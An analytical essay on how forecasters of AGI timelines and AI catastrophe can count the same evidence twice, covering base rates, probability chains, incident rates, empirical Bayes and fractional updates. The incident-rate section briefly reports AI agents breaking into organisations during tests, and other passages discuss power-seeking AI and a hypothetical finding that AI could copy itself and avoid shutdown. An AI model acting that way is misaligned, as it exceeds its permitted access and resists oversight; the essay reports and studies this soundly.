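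Revenue was the real surprise, but part of the miss came from an outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so with the correct starting figure even the optimists among them would have forecast about $19 billion. The forecaster should therefore update only on the gap between $19 billion and $30 billion, and attribute the rest of the miss to the outdated figure.

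Epoch AI adds that the group shouldn't update much on the SWE-bench result, but that individuals may need to, because they had predicted different scores. How much a surprising benchmark score should change someone's AGI forecast also depends on the reasons for the forecast. Some people expect AGI late because they expect slow benchmark progress. Others expect fast benchmark progress but doubt that it means much, so a high score hardly surprises them.

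A forecaster can push back their timelines even after a year of faster-than-usual progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that the 50% time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress by that measure was roughly 50% faster than in the past. But the forecaster had thought 50% horizons might plausibly have reached eight hours by then, and they hadn't come close. The post lowers the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, which roughly halves the odds. The probability for 2033 falls only from 50% to 45%, partly because the steady progress also made an early plateau less likely.

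Someone who had expected the old 210-day rate to continue should have moved the other way on the same data. Lifland made this point about several forecasters. He thought Kokotajlo, who had given AGI a 50% chance by 2027, should lower his estimate a little. He thought his own estimate of 20% to 25% should stay about the same, and that anyone at 10% or below should probably raise their estimate.

The surprise depends on how accurately METR measured GPT-5. Its estimate on the old task suite was 138 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. The January revision raised the estimate to 214 minutes, or 1.2 doublings short, which removed about a third of the shortfall without any change in the model, though the March correction may have restored some of it. A reader of the Redwood post also asked whether its writer had read too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5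 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

AI progress in 2026 has also been faster than some forecasters expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who now works at METR, describes predictions for software engineering that seemed much too conservative a month after she made them. When she made them, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A 20-hour result in December would have been close to what that trend predicted, so it would have given little reason to change a forecast based on the trend. The same result in spring would justify an earlier date, but only to the extent that it came ahead of the trend.

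## Forecasts of AI risk

AI has never caused human extinction, so anyone who wants a historical base rate for it has to take one from other events. Forecasters have looked at the fate of other species, other inventions that people feared, and smaller accidents involving AI. A forecaster who worries about AI tends to choose events that resemble what she fears. She then has to avoid counting the same worry again when she adjusts the rate.

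### Species displaced by more capable ones

A popular analogy compares humans facing superhuman AI with the animals that faced the first humans. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, derives a probability from it. About half of all megafauna species, the largest land animals, died out shortly after humans arrived, so a forecaster who treats humanity as one such species would estimate a 50% chance that superhuman AI eventually drives it extinct.

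That rate comes from a single, exceptionally capable new species, humans. Other apes are also intelligent, but Freitas-Groff knows of none that drove another species extinct. He quotes Joseph Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. He therefore also divides the human figure by the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6.25%, and by about 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11%.

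Suppose a forecaster starts from a probability of 6.25%, or odds of 1 to 15, and then becomes convinced that AI's advantage over humans will resemble humans' advantage over mammoths rather than a gorilla's advantage over its neighbours. She should move to 50%, which multiplies her odds by 15. But if she starts from 50% and multiplies her odds by 15 for the same reason, she reaches 94%. She has then counted the advantage twice, because every case behind the 50% already involved a huge advantage in capability.

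A forecaster can still use the conditional likelihood ratio to adjust for differences between AI and early humans. Freitas-Groff suggests that the historical rate may be too low because absolute intelligence could matter as well as relative intelligence, especially if AI can improve itself. Freitas-Groff also suggests that it may be too high because humans potentially get to design AGI, whereas mammoths could not design humans.

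Freitas-Groff recommends then updating the historical rate on intuitive arguments about AI, by asking how much they change the odds. This is good advice, but he also observes that most arguments about AI risk are arguments about intelligence in general. One example is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources and self-preservation, which should apply to newly intelligent animals as well as to AI. If humans wiped out the megafauna partly by taking resources for themselves, the 50% rate already reflects this tendency, and a forecaster should update only if she expects it to be stronger in AI. Freitas-Groff presents his rates before any such update, so his document shows only that double counting is possible.

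His prior also partly accounts for the speed of AI. For the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears, he gives half the weight to the assumption that it acts no faster than a biological species and so would cause almost no extinctions in that time. He gives the other half to the assumption that its effects depend on how much computation it performs, which fits the whole human record into fifty years. This weighting reduces the 50% to 25%. Somebody who then raises the 25% because AI thinks quickly is repeating an adjustment already included in the prior.

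The prior also depends on which group of species the forecaster chooses. A projection for all mammals, which Freitas-Groff also uses, has about 16% of species going extinct within a century. A forecaster might prefer megafauna because humans are also large mammals, a reason that doesn't depend on the death toll. If she prefers them because their history is the most alarming, she is choosing the class for the estimate it produces. This problem is worse in collections of historical warnings. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligence, argues that the stronger party often dictates the future. But examples picked to illustrate a danger can't supply a base rate unless someone also counts the cases in which the stronger party did little harm.

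Two of Freitas-Groff's other classes contain the same kind of overlap. One consists of inventions that an observer might have feared would cause extinction, and gives a fifty-year risk of about 4%. The other consists of known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, and gives about 0.005%. He includes AI in the second class because people have made a plausible case that it could kill everyone. A forecaster therefore has no reason to raise either figure just because such a case exists, although she could raise them if she finds it stronger than the case for the other threats.

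### Links in a chain

A forecaster can split the risk into steps and multiply their probabilities instead of borrowing a single rate. Carlsmith (2022) does this for the risk of AI systems seizing power in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), his first premise is that highly capable AI will become possible and affordable to build. His last two are that power-seeking by AI will permanently disempower humanity and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

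Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. However, a forecaster may let one fact raise the probabilities of several steps when it bears on only one. Carlsmith describes his own numbers as subjective probabilities for imprecisely defined claims, and imprecision makes it harder to tell which step a fact bears on. This is a reason to use such a chain with care, but it doesn't show that he counted any evidence twice.

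Fast AI progress is the evidence forecasters are most likely to double count. It clearly raises the chance that AGI arrives by a given date. Whether it also raises the chance of catastrophe given AGI depends on why the forecaster thinks AGI is dangerous. For example, it could do so if she thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous because people would have had less time to prepare.

| AGI arrives | Probability before the news | Probability after the news | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives then |
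|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| In 5 to 15 years | 30% | 30% | 10% |

The news raises the forecaster's probability that AGI arrives within fifteen years and causes a catastrophe from 5% to 9%. Her probability of AGI in that period rises from 40% to 60%, and her probability of catastrophe given AGI rises from 12.5% to 15%, because early arrivals now make up a larger share of the AGI scenarios. If she had updated only the probability of AGI, she would have got 7.5%, which is too low.

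She would be double counting if she also raised the last column by half, to 30% and 15%, on the grounds that fast progress leaves less time to prepare. That would give 13.5%, but she had already accounted for the lack of time by putting 20% in the top row instead of 10%. If she thought the danger was the same whenever AGI arrived, the news should not change the second step at all.

Fast progress can also make the second step less likely. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 forecasters how their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 would change if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten would raise their estimate, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of more dangerous AI to come.

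One participant in the study came close to double counting. Asked what they would think if METR or a similar group found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, they answered, "Baseline p(x-risk) of 35%, plus 10% for shorter timelines". The same person had listed rapid progress among the best arguments for concern, so the 35% may already have assumed fairly short timelines. The extra ten points could still be right, since the finding would be news to anyone who wasn't sure of it. But a forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold with and without the finding, weighted by the chance of each. If the finding has a 25% chance, a forecaster at 35% who would rise to 45% with it must fall to about 32% without it.

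Multiplying a chain of probabilities can also make a forecast too low. The sceptics in the study often argued that many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. If there are five such things, each with a 50% chance when considered alone, multiplying gives about 3%. But if they share a cause, such as governments failing to take AI seriously, each becomes more likely once the earlier ones have happened. With a 50% chance for the first and 80% for each of the rest, the answer is about 20%. Using the lower figure would mean counting the same reason for optimism five times. Concerned participants who argued that many things must go right for humanity to survive could make the same mistake and underestimate the chance of survival.

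### Incident rates

Forecasters can also extrapolate from accidents that AI has already caused, and an accident often prompts them to do so. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the month before. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. People who heard this news wanted to know how often such incidents happen.

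Suppose a forecaster has a record of one serious event in ten system-years, where a system-year is one AI system running for one year. Three more events in the next two system-years raise her estimated rate from 0.1 to 4/12, or 0.33, per system-year. But if she takes her record from an updated database that already includes those three events, her starting rate is 0.33. Adding the same three events and two system-years again, because the events are in the news, gives 7/14, or 0.5. If events occur independently at a steady rate, counting them twice raises the estimated chance of at least one event in the next system-year from 28% to 39%.

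The forecaster might defend the rate of 0.5 as caution, since the newest systems may be more dangerous than those in the old record. If she believes that, she should give the old record less weight. The new systems had three events in two system-years, or 1.5 per system-year. Counting those events twice gives a rate that fits neither the belief that the new systems are like the old ones nor the belief that they are more dangerous.

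An incident can distort the rate even if the forecaster counts it only once. At the old rate of 0.1 events per system-year, the chance of three or more events in two system-years is about 1 in 870. Seeing that many would be strong evidence of a higher rate if she had chosen those systems in advance. But if she was following a hundred similar groups of systems and calculated a rate for whichever had a bad run, there was an 11% chance that at least one group would have three or more events even at the old rate.

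I could find no clear published case of a forecaster entering an incident twice.

Freitas-Groff estimates a rate from the AI Incident Database, whose records begin in 1982. His estimate predates the 2026 incidents, and he warns that there are too few fatal cases to infer much about extinction. He expects the rate to understate future danger because AI will become more powerful. Before adjusting for this, a forecaster should check which systems caused the recorded incidents. If most of those systems were recent and powerful, the rate already reflects some of the growth in capability.

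### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

In April and May 2023, the study by Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned participants for eight weeks of debate. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The gap between the groups is wider than in the tournament because the institute recruited people who disagreed strongly. Group members who share reading also provide less evidence than eleven independent forecasters would.

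| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| A severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments than the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations of danger.

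Either group could double count the evidence in its starting point. A concerned forecaster would do so by beginning with the extinction of large mammals and then raising the estimate on the grounds that AI will be far more capable than humans. The study does not show that anyone did this, and several concerned participants thought base rates were of little use for AI.

A sceptic whose prior is low because the world changes slowly could count that slowness twice. One sceptic argued that AGI would take a long time to build, then a long time to become misaligned, and then a long time to kill everyone. These delays add up if they come one after another. But a forecaster with such a prior has already allowed for ordinary delays, and should lower the probability further only for delays that are unusually long in the case of AI.

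Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but applying this principle can lead to another form of double counting. A low prior already makes strong evidence necessary. At a prior of 0.1%, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises the probability only to 4.8%. If a sceptic cuts the ratio to 5 because the conclusion is extraordinary, she ends at 0.5% and has penalised the claim twice. She can reasonably cut the ratio on the grounds that long theoretical arguments have often proved wrong, which is a fact about the argument and not about its conclusion.

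Some of the later evidence was clearly already in the priors. GPT-4 was available when the project began, so a participant who raised a forecast in May because of GPT-4 itself would have been counting it twice. No concerned participant raised a forecast, and six lowered theirs. Three of the six cited the reaction of policymakers and the public, which was still unfolding. One, who moved from 25% to 20%, said the reaction had exceeded already fairly high expectations. Another, who moved from 21% to 18%, had not really included regulation in the original forecast, so neither seems to have counted evidence twice.

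A fourth member of the concerned group lowered a forecast after learning more about how often other species went extinct once humans arrived. This evidence corrects the prior, so any adjustments for AI should start from the new figure.

The groups also differed in how much their forecasts already allowed for future evidence. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that METR or a similar group would find the dangerous abilities described above by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. The median sceptic's risk estimate would be 1.0% after such a finding and 0.1% without it. The concerned group's median risk estimate, which already allowed for a fair chance of the finding, would fall from 25% to about 23% without it.

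Further progress towards powerful AI should have less effect on forecasts of catastrophe, because both groups were already about 90% sure that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. If catastrophe requires powerful AI, becoming certain of its arrival would raise the concerned group's forecast only from 20% to about 23%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.13%. A larger increase would have to come from earlier arrival or from evidence that such AI is dangerous. The superforecasters may well have reason to update on earlier arrival. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports that a September 2025 follow-up found they had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI then achieved. Their forecasts mostly did not include progress that fast, so they can still update on it.

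## When the same data may be used twice

Using the same data twice is sometimes legitimate. Statisticians often estimate a prior from a group of cases and then apply it to each case in the group. Some philosophers also argue that scientists can tune a model to a set of observations and still count those observations as evidence for it. Both can be sound, but neither justifies a forecaster in multiplying her odds twice for the same fact.

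### Estimating a prior from the cases themselves

In *empirical Bayes* methods, a statistician estimates the prior from the observed data and then "proceeds as though the prior were known", in the words of the textbook chapter *The empirical Bayes approach*. This helps correct extreme measurements, which are usually extreme partly by chance. In a prostate study that *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (2010) reanalyses, the gene with the largest measured effect scored 5.29. Given the results for all the other genes, its true effect was probably closer to 4.11.

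Efron and Morris (1975) give the standard calculation. Write s² for the variance of the measurement error and t² for the variance of the true values. The estimate for each case is then

average + t² / (t² + s²) × (measured value − average)

The statistician can estimate t² by subtracting s² from the variance of the measurements. If the cases hardly differ, t² is small and every estimate is close to the average.

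Suppose a forecaster measures how fast several technical fields are advancing, with a typical error of 4 percentage points, so s² is 16. She measures AI at 22% a year. The other fields average 10%, and their measurements vary only as much as measurement error would produce. If she estimated the prior from only those fields, she would conclude that all fields advance at 10%. The table shows what happens when she includes AI.

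| Other fields | Average including AI | Estimated t² | Weight on AI's own measurement | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10.1% | 1.3 | 7% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 13.0% | 30.7 | 66% | 18.9% |

AI barely affects a prior built from a hundred fields. If the prior is built from only four, AI's measurement is the main reason to think that fields differ, and because they seem to differ, the forecaster gives that same measurement most of the weight.

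The 18.9% isn't necessarily too high. Data from three fields can't show that every field advances at the same pace, and AI's figure is evidence that they don't. Here, using AI's measurement twice mainly makes her overconfident if she treats the estimated prior as known. The standard calculation does this and gives her estimate a typical error of 3.2 points. If she instead treats the prior's average and spread as uncertain, starting with all values equally likely, she gets an estimate of 19.6% with a typical error of 4.2 points.

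*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) criticises empirical Bayes in general for using the data twice and ignoring the uncertainty in the estimated prior. As a result, its intervals contain the truth less often than they should, especially in small samples. They can even shrink to a single value, as *ebnm* (2021) shows with experiments on test coaching in eight American high schools. The results were consistent with coaching having the same effect in every school, and the estimated prior was a single value, so each school's interval was too, which is useless in practice. According to *Small-scale inference* (2011), Carl Morris, who helped develop empirical Bayes, used fully Bayesian methods for small numbers of comparisons.

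AI forecasters nearly always have small samples. Davidson's list of ambitious technologies, for example, had 11 entries. AI was not one of them, so its record could not directly affect the median completion time. A forecaster who adds AI to such a list can no longer cite the resulting base rate as an independent check on her beliefs about AI.

### Tuning climate models

Climate scientists have a similar dispute. Their models include quantities that nobody can measure well, such as the cooling caused by aerosols (small particles, many of them from industry). Scientists *calibrate* a model by choosing the values that best reproduce past observations. Many scientists hold that the model's agreement with those same observations cannot then count in its favour.

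Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, disagree. They treat a model as a family of versions, one for each possible setting of the unknown quantities. The probability that the model gives to the evidence E is an average over its versions:

P(E | model) = sum of P(version | model) × P(E | version)

Bayes' rule raises the probability of the versions of a model that fit the evidence well, which is calibration. It also raises the probability of any model whose versions fit better on average than a rival's, which is confirmation. A single use of the evidence produces both changes, just as one run of failures could change both the estimated annual chance of AGI and the weights on Davidson's rival models.

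Averaging over all of a model's versions prevents double counting. Suppose a rigid model has one version, which gave the evidence a 50% chance. A flexible model has ten equally likely versions, one of which made the evidence certain while the other nine ruled it out. On average, the flexible model gave the evidence a 10% chance, so the evidence favours the rigid model by 5 to 1. A scientist who first tunes the flexible model to its one successful version, and then compares 100% with 50%, will wrongly conclude that the evidence favours the flexible model by 2 to 1.

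Steele and Werndl point out that climate scientists already use the same data both to test models and to calibrate them. Harvey and Kaufmann used temperature records from the past two and a half centuries to compare models driven by both human and natural influences with models driven by human influences alone. All the best-performing versions included natural influences. They also used the same records to rule out the stronger half of the range of aerosol cooling they had considered.

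The philosopher John Worrall defends the opposing rule. According to Steele and Werndl's *Model-Selection Theory* (2016), he accepts that data used to set a theory's free parameters support the tuned version over other versions, but denies that they support the theory itself. For example, Ptolemy's astronomy could reproduce the apparent backward motion of the planets once astronomers had adjusted it. In Copernicus's system, this motion followed from the basic geometry, so it seems to be better evidence for his theory than for Ptolemy's.

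Steele and Werndl reply that Bayesian reasoning supports Worrall's rule only in special cases. In one example, two equally plausible models have three free parameters each and no random error. Three data points determine the parameters of each model without favouring either model. A fourth point, with a value of 10, matches one model's prediction and refutes the other model, which predicted about 11.1, so only the fourth point helps to decide between them. But real models usually allow for error, so no version is ruled out completely, and every data point can affect both the parameter values and the choice of model.

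Mayo's *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008) takes a position between these two. Her test is whether the data would probably have fitted the hypothesis less well if the hypothesis were false. Measuring a table with a ruler passes, even though the same reading is used both to form a belief about the table's length and to support it, because a ruler would rarely give that reading for a table of a different length. Searching through many factors and reporting only the impressive correlations fails. If a forecaster tries 20 unrelated indicators, each with a 5% chance of appearing to predict AI progress by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

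Mayo's test is a useful check on informal forecasts, where nobody has listed all the versions or given them prior probabilities. When someone has done both, Steele and Werndl have the better general argument. A forecaster can use the same measurements to estimate a doubling time and to choose between a steady trend and an accelerating one, provided she fits both together and averages over the parameter values of each curve. She shouldn't tune the accelerating curve first and then compare only the best fits.

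It can also be unclear how closely scientists tuned a model to the data. A RealClimate post (2016) disputed a claim that scientists had calibrated nearly every climate model precisely to the twentieth-century record. The models' simulated warming over the century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17°C, too wide a spread for precise tuning. Scientists had used some of the record, so a good match to it was still some evidence for a model, though not entirely new evidence.

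Some climate scientists separately worry that the future climate may behave so differently from the past that old data can't calibrate or confirm a forecast of it. AI forecasters who extrapolate trends face the same problem. Holding out some of the past data for testing wouldn't solve it, because the held-out data would be just as irrelevant.

### Using one likelihood ratio twice

Steele and Werndl do not defend a forecaster who updates on a fact that her prior already includes. They give the example of a detective who finds an expensive earring and some strands of hair at a murder scene and says the most plausible suspect is a rich lady visiting the manor. His opinion already takes the earring and hair into account, so he can't use them again to become more certain. In the climate examples, by contrast, the prior probabilities of the versions did not take the temperature data into account,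 so the data entered the calculation only once.

Double counting can still occur when scientists choose which models to consider. If they discard models that fit the evidence badly and then divide all their prior probability among the rest, they overestimate how plausible the remaining models were before the evidence. Steele and Werndl suggest giving the remaining models a total prior probability below one. The same applies to a forecaster who compares three curves after discarding a dozen that didn't match recent progress, because she would have given the discarded curves some probability before seeing that progress.

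### The problem of old evidence

To avoid the detective's mistake, a forecaster needs to know what she would have believed without the evidence. Philosophers have found this hard to determine when trying to solve a puzzle from Glymour's *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980).

In 1915, Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, yet other physicists found the argument very persuasive. Bayes' rule seems to imply that it should not have moved them at all. For a theory T and evidence e,

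P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e)

If everyone already knows the evidence e, then P(e) and P(e | T) are both 1 for a new theory T, so P(T | e) equals P(T). Glymour thought it absurd that old evidence could never support a new theory.

If a forecaster's probability already includes a fact, updating on that fact again should leave her probability unchanged, since she has nothing new to learn from it. But this doesn't help her work out how much of her probability depends on the fact. If she has known for years that training compute is growing fast, she gives that fact a probability of 1 whatever she believes about AGI.

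*A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014) describes a counterfactual solution proposed by the philosopher Colin Howson. The forecaster removes the fact from her background knowledge and asks how much her odds would change if she learned it now. Davidson's imagined observer, isolated since 1956, is an elaborate version of this. The method is easy to apply to coins, because someone who has just seen two heads and a tail can still calculate that a fair coin had a 3/8 chance of producing them.

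Mercury is a harder case, as Glymour explains, because confidence in the anomaly grew gradually, so there is no single earlier date at which to ask what astronomers believed. Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, Newcomb obtained a substantially larger value around 1890, and Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's figure by a different method in 1912. Forecasters also learned about AI progress gradually, from many results over many years.

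A forecaster who imagines not knowing that AI has advanced quickly should also forget what followed from it, such as the investment it attracted, the experts who moved their forecasts to earlier dates and the new data centres. If she keeps any of these, she can infer much of the progress from them. But if she removes them all, she is imagining a very different world, and the probability she would assign in it may be little more than a guess. She might not even have thought of the hypothesis. Without recent progress in language models, few people would have asked when an AI could do a month of software engineering.

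In 1915 Einstein already knew about the anomaly, but he had to discover that his theory explained it. Daniel Garber, Richard Jeffrey and Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a different solution, which treats this discovery, rather than the anomaly itself, as the new evidence. *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* combines their idea with Howson's. Pregel (2023) objects that the scientists who made the discovery did know the old evidence, so a calculation that artificially removes it can't explain why they changed their minds. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that Garber's approach cannot work at all and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough.

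A forecaster doesn't have to settle this debate. If she has known for years that compute was growing, but only now sees why this matters for AGI, her previous probability did not reflect the connection, and she may update on it. She can't do so if the connection was already one of her reasons for choosing the prior.

A rough counterfactual can also be enough to catch a large error. Suppose a forecaster thinks she would have given AGI within fifteen years a probability between 5% and 15% if she hadn't known about recent progress, and she gives that progress a likelihood ratio of 3. Her probability should now be between 14% and 35%. If her forecast is 50%, she needs to find other evidence for it or consider whether she has counted the progress twice.

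### Leaving evidence out

Ignoring every fact that could already be in the prior, to avoid double counting, is also a mistake if the prior contains only part of the fact. Steele and Werndl similarly object that dividing data into one part for calibration and another for confirmation can throw away valuable information.

Suppose a forecaster's prior is 20% and a new fact would have a likelihood ratio of 4 if none of it were in the prior. The correct posterior depends on the conditional likelihood ratio, which measures how much the fact adds to the evidence already in the prior.

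| Conditional likelihood ratio | Correct probability | If she ignores the fact | If she counts it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 43% | 20% | 50% |

With a conditional ratio of 2, her odds are wrong by a factor of 2 whether she ignores the fact or counts it in full. In general, when the conditional ratio lies between 1 and the full ratio, ignoring the fact distorts the odds more than counting it in full if the conditional ratio is greater than the square root of the full ratio. A forecaster who can't estimate the overlap precisely may still be able to tell whether the conditional ratio is above or below that square root. If she can't, using the square root, which is 2 here, as her ratio limits the error to a factor of 2 in either direction.

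Small omissions also add up. If three facts each have a conditional ratio of 1.5 given the prior and the facts before them, together they should raise her forecast from 20% to 46%. If she dismisses each one because it is mostly in the prior already, her forecast stays at 20%.

A forecaster will bias her forecast if she checks for double counting more strictly on one side than the other. Suppose she starts at 20%, then sees an encouraging result with a conditional ratio of 2 and a discouraging one with a conditional ratio of one half. Together they should leave her at 20%. If she ignores the encouraging result because her prior already reflects fast progress, but counts the discouraging one without asking whether her prior reflects that too, she falls to 11%.

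## Keeping the prior and the update apart

Starting with a base rate does not by itself prevent double counting. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt in which a language model has to give the historical frequency of similar events before it considers the details of the question, and then adjust for the particular circumstances. But deciding which events are similar requires some of those details, so the base rate already reflects them. To avoid counting them twice, a forecaster needs to list the facts she used to choose the prior and check each later fact against that list.

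### A written list

Davidson imagines an observer, isolated since 1956, who learns only what inputs have gone into AI research and that AGI has not arrived. In an appendix, Davidson turns this thought experiment into two lists of evidence.

| The prior may use | The prior may not use |
|---|---|
| A serious scientific field has aimed to build AGI since 1956 | Anything AI researchers have achieved, or the methods they used |
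| Science has produced many important technologies, and the number of researchers has grown exponentially since about 1950 | Extrapolations of AI progress, and comparisons of AI systems with humans |
| Most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle | AI researchers' beliefs about when AGI will arrive |
| AGI is an ambitious goal that would probably change society greatly | Estimates of what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come |
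| Past and projected years of work, numbers of researchers and compute | Estimates of how much computation AGI requires |
| Some intuitions about which forecasts would be unreasonable | Comparisons of AI systems' designs with the brain, physical limits, and theorems from computer science |

The right-hand column rules out even the modest argument, in 2021, that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way off. A forecaster deciding what to update on can see that the prior excludes benchmark records but may already include compute growth.

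The table's columns are harder to keep separate than they appear. Nobody in 1956 could have known that AI would become a serious scientific field rather than a passing fad within computer science, so Davidson imagines telling the observer that it did. He does the same with a few other later facts. Each addition is reasonable, but an observer who is told enough of these facts is no longer isolated.

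Some permitted facts are also evidence for forbidden ones. An observer who hears that the number of AI researchers has grown by 11% a year might guess that the field has had impressive results, because people seldom join a field that is making no progress. Davidson acknowledges that this growth is evidence of progress and says his trial definitions do not explicitly model it. His formulas avoid this particular overlap, but the inference could easily influence someone who imagines being the observer and asks whether 8% feels right.

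Expert opinion also appears in both the prior and the update. Davidson cites a 2017 survey that asked AI researchers when AI would exceed human performance to support the claim that experts think AGI is feasible. He later names the same survey as evidence that could move readers away from his prior. His biological estimates of the compute needed for AGI also belong in the update, and he admits that using them departs somewhat from the spirit of the report.

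Recording where each item came from also helps. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* points out that six of the nine pieces in Karnofsky's summary table were analyses by Open Philanthropy, which he headed at the time. Karnofsky had said so, and the critics largely agreed with how he interpreted the analyses. A common origin doesn't prove that two reports overlap, but forecasters can use it to decide where to look for shared data, such as the computing prices that Davidson took from Cotra.

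### What was typical of the class

After making the list, the forecaster can ask how likely each new fact was for a typical member of the reference class. Davidson did this for research growth by counting only growth above the rate he expected of an ordinary field (his g_exp). The forecaster can ask the same question about facts that have no growth rate.

Suppose 8% of comparable projects succeed within the next sixteen years, and 80% of all comparable projects have produced results as striking as AI's by this stage. Even if every successful project is among that 80%, only 10% of the projects with such results will succeed, so the results can raise the forecast from 8% to 10% at most. If half the projects had such results, the limit would be 16%. A likelihood ratio of 3, which raises 8% to 21%, is possible only if fewer than about 40% of the projects had such results.

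Carlsmith describes the same limit on how people can expect their own beliefs to change. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. A forecaster at 8% who thinks she will probably be at 16% after seeing next year's models should therefore raise her estimate now. If the models turn out as she expected, she will already have counted most of that evidence.

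Before updating on an unusual feature of AI research, a forecaster needs to know whether that feature was more common among past projects that soon succeeded than among the rest. Rarity alone doesn't justify an update. Few past projects announced their results on social media, for example, but that hardly bears on when AI researchers will succeed. To make the comparison, she needs a record of what each field had achieved along the way, not just a list of completion times.

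*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives a prompt for language models that forecast yes-or-no questions. In some versions, the prompt includes a summary of the evidence the model has already gathered, followed by the new evidence. The model then rates from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would be if the answer were yes, and separately how typical it would be if the answer were no. The prompt also draws attention to what the new evidence adds to what is already known. A human forecaster could at least use the same wording.

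Writing out the earlier evidence doesn't remove all the overlap, though. In an example about a share price, the summary lists a rising trend from August to October as evidence for yes, and a flat or falling price over the last ten days of October as evidence for no. Those ten days are part of the longer trend. The summary also includes the base rate that stocks generally go up, and a forecaster who started from that base rate would count it twice by updating on it.

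### Fractional updates

Often a forecaster will know that a fact overlaps with her prior but not by how much. She can then raise its likelihood ratio to a power w between 0 and 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^w

A power of 0 ignores the fact and a power of 1 counts it in full. Counting a fact twice is the same as using a power of 2, so a fractional power corrects in the opposite direction. The table starts from 8% and shows how much the choice of power matters for a fairly weak piece of evidence and a strong one.

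| Power | Likelihood ratio of 3 | Likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 45% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% |

Statisticians use the same device under names such as power posteriors and tempered likelihoods. They usually use it to guard against a wrong model, since ordinary Bayesian analysis is optimal only if the model is right, as *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) points out. *Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023) cites an experiment in which fractional updates outperformed ordinary ones in a badly specified regression. *Advances in Bayesian model selection consistency for high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2024) describes a use closer to double counting, which earlier work explained as a way to prevent overfitting when the same data enter both the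 prior and the likelihood.

These results support the general idea, but they don't show which power an AI forecaster should use. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) describes two ways to choose one. The first scores different powers by how well they predict the data in sequence. The second, which Holmes and Walker propose in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017), compares how much information the fractional and ordinary updates are expected to provide. Both require a statistical model, and the first also requires a data set to score. A forecaster with only a single survey and a rough guess at its likelihood ratio has neither, so she has to guess the power too.

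She should therefore choose a low and a high power and report both results. With powers of 0.2 and 0.8, a likelihood ratio of 3 gives forecasts of 10% and 17%, a range narrow enough for many purposes. A ratio of 20 gives 14% and 49%. The overlap then matters more than almost anything else in the forecast, and she would do better to investigate it than to settle for the middle of the range.

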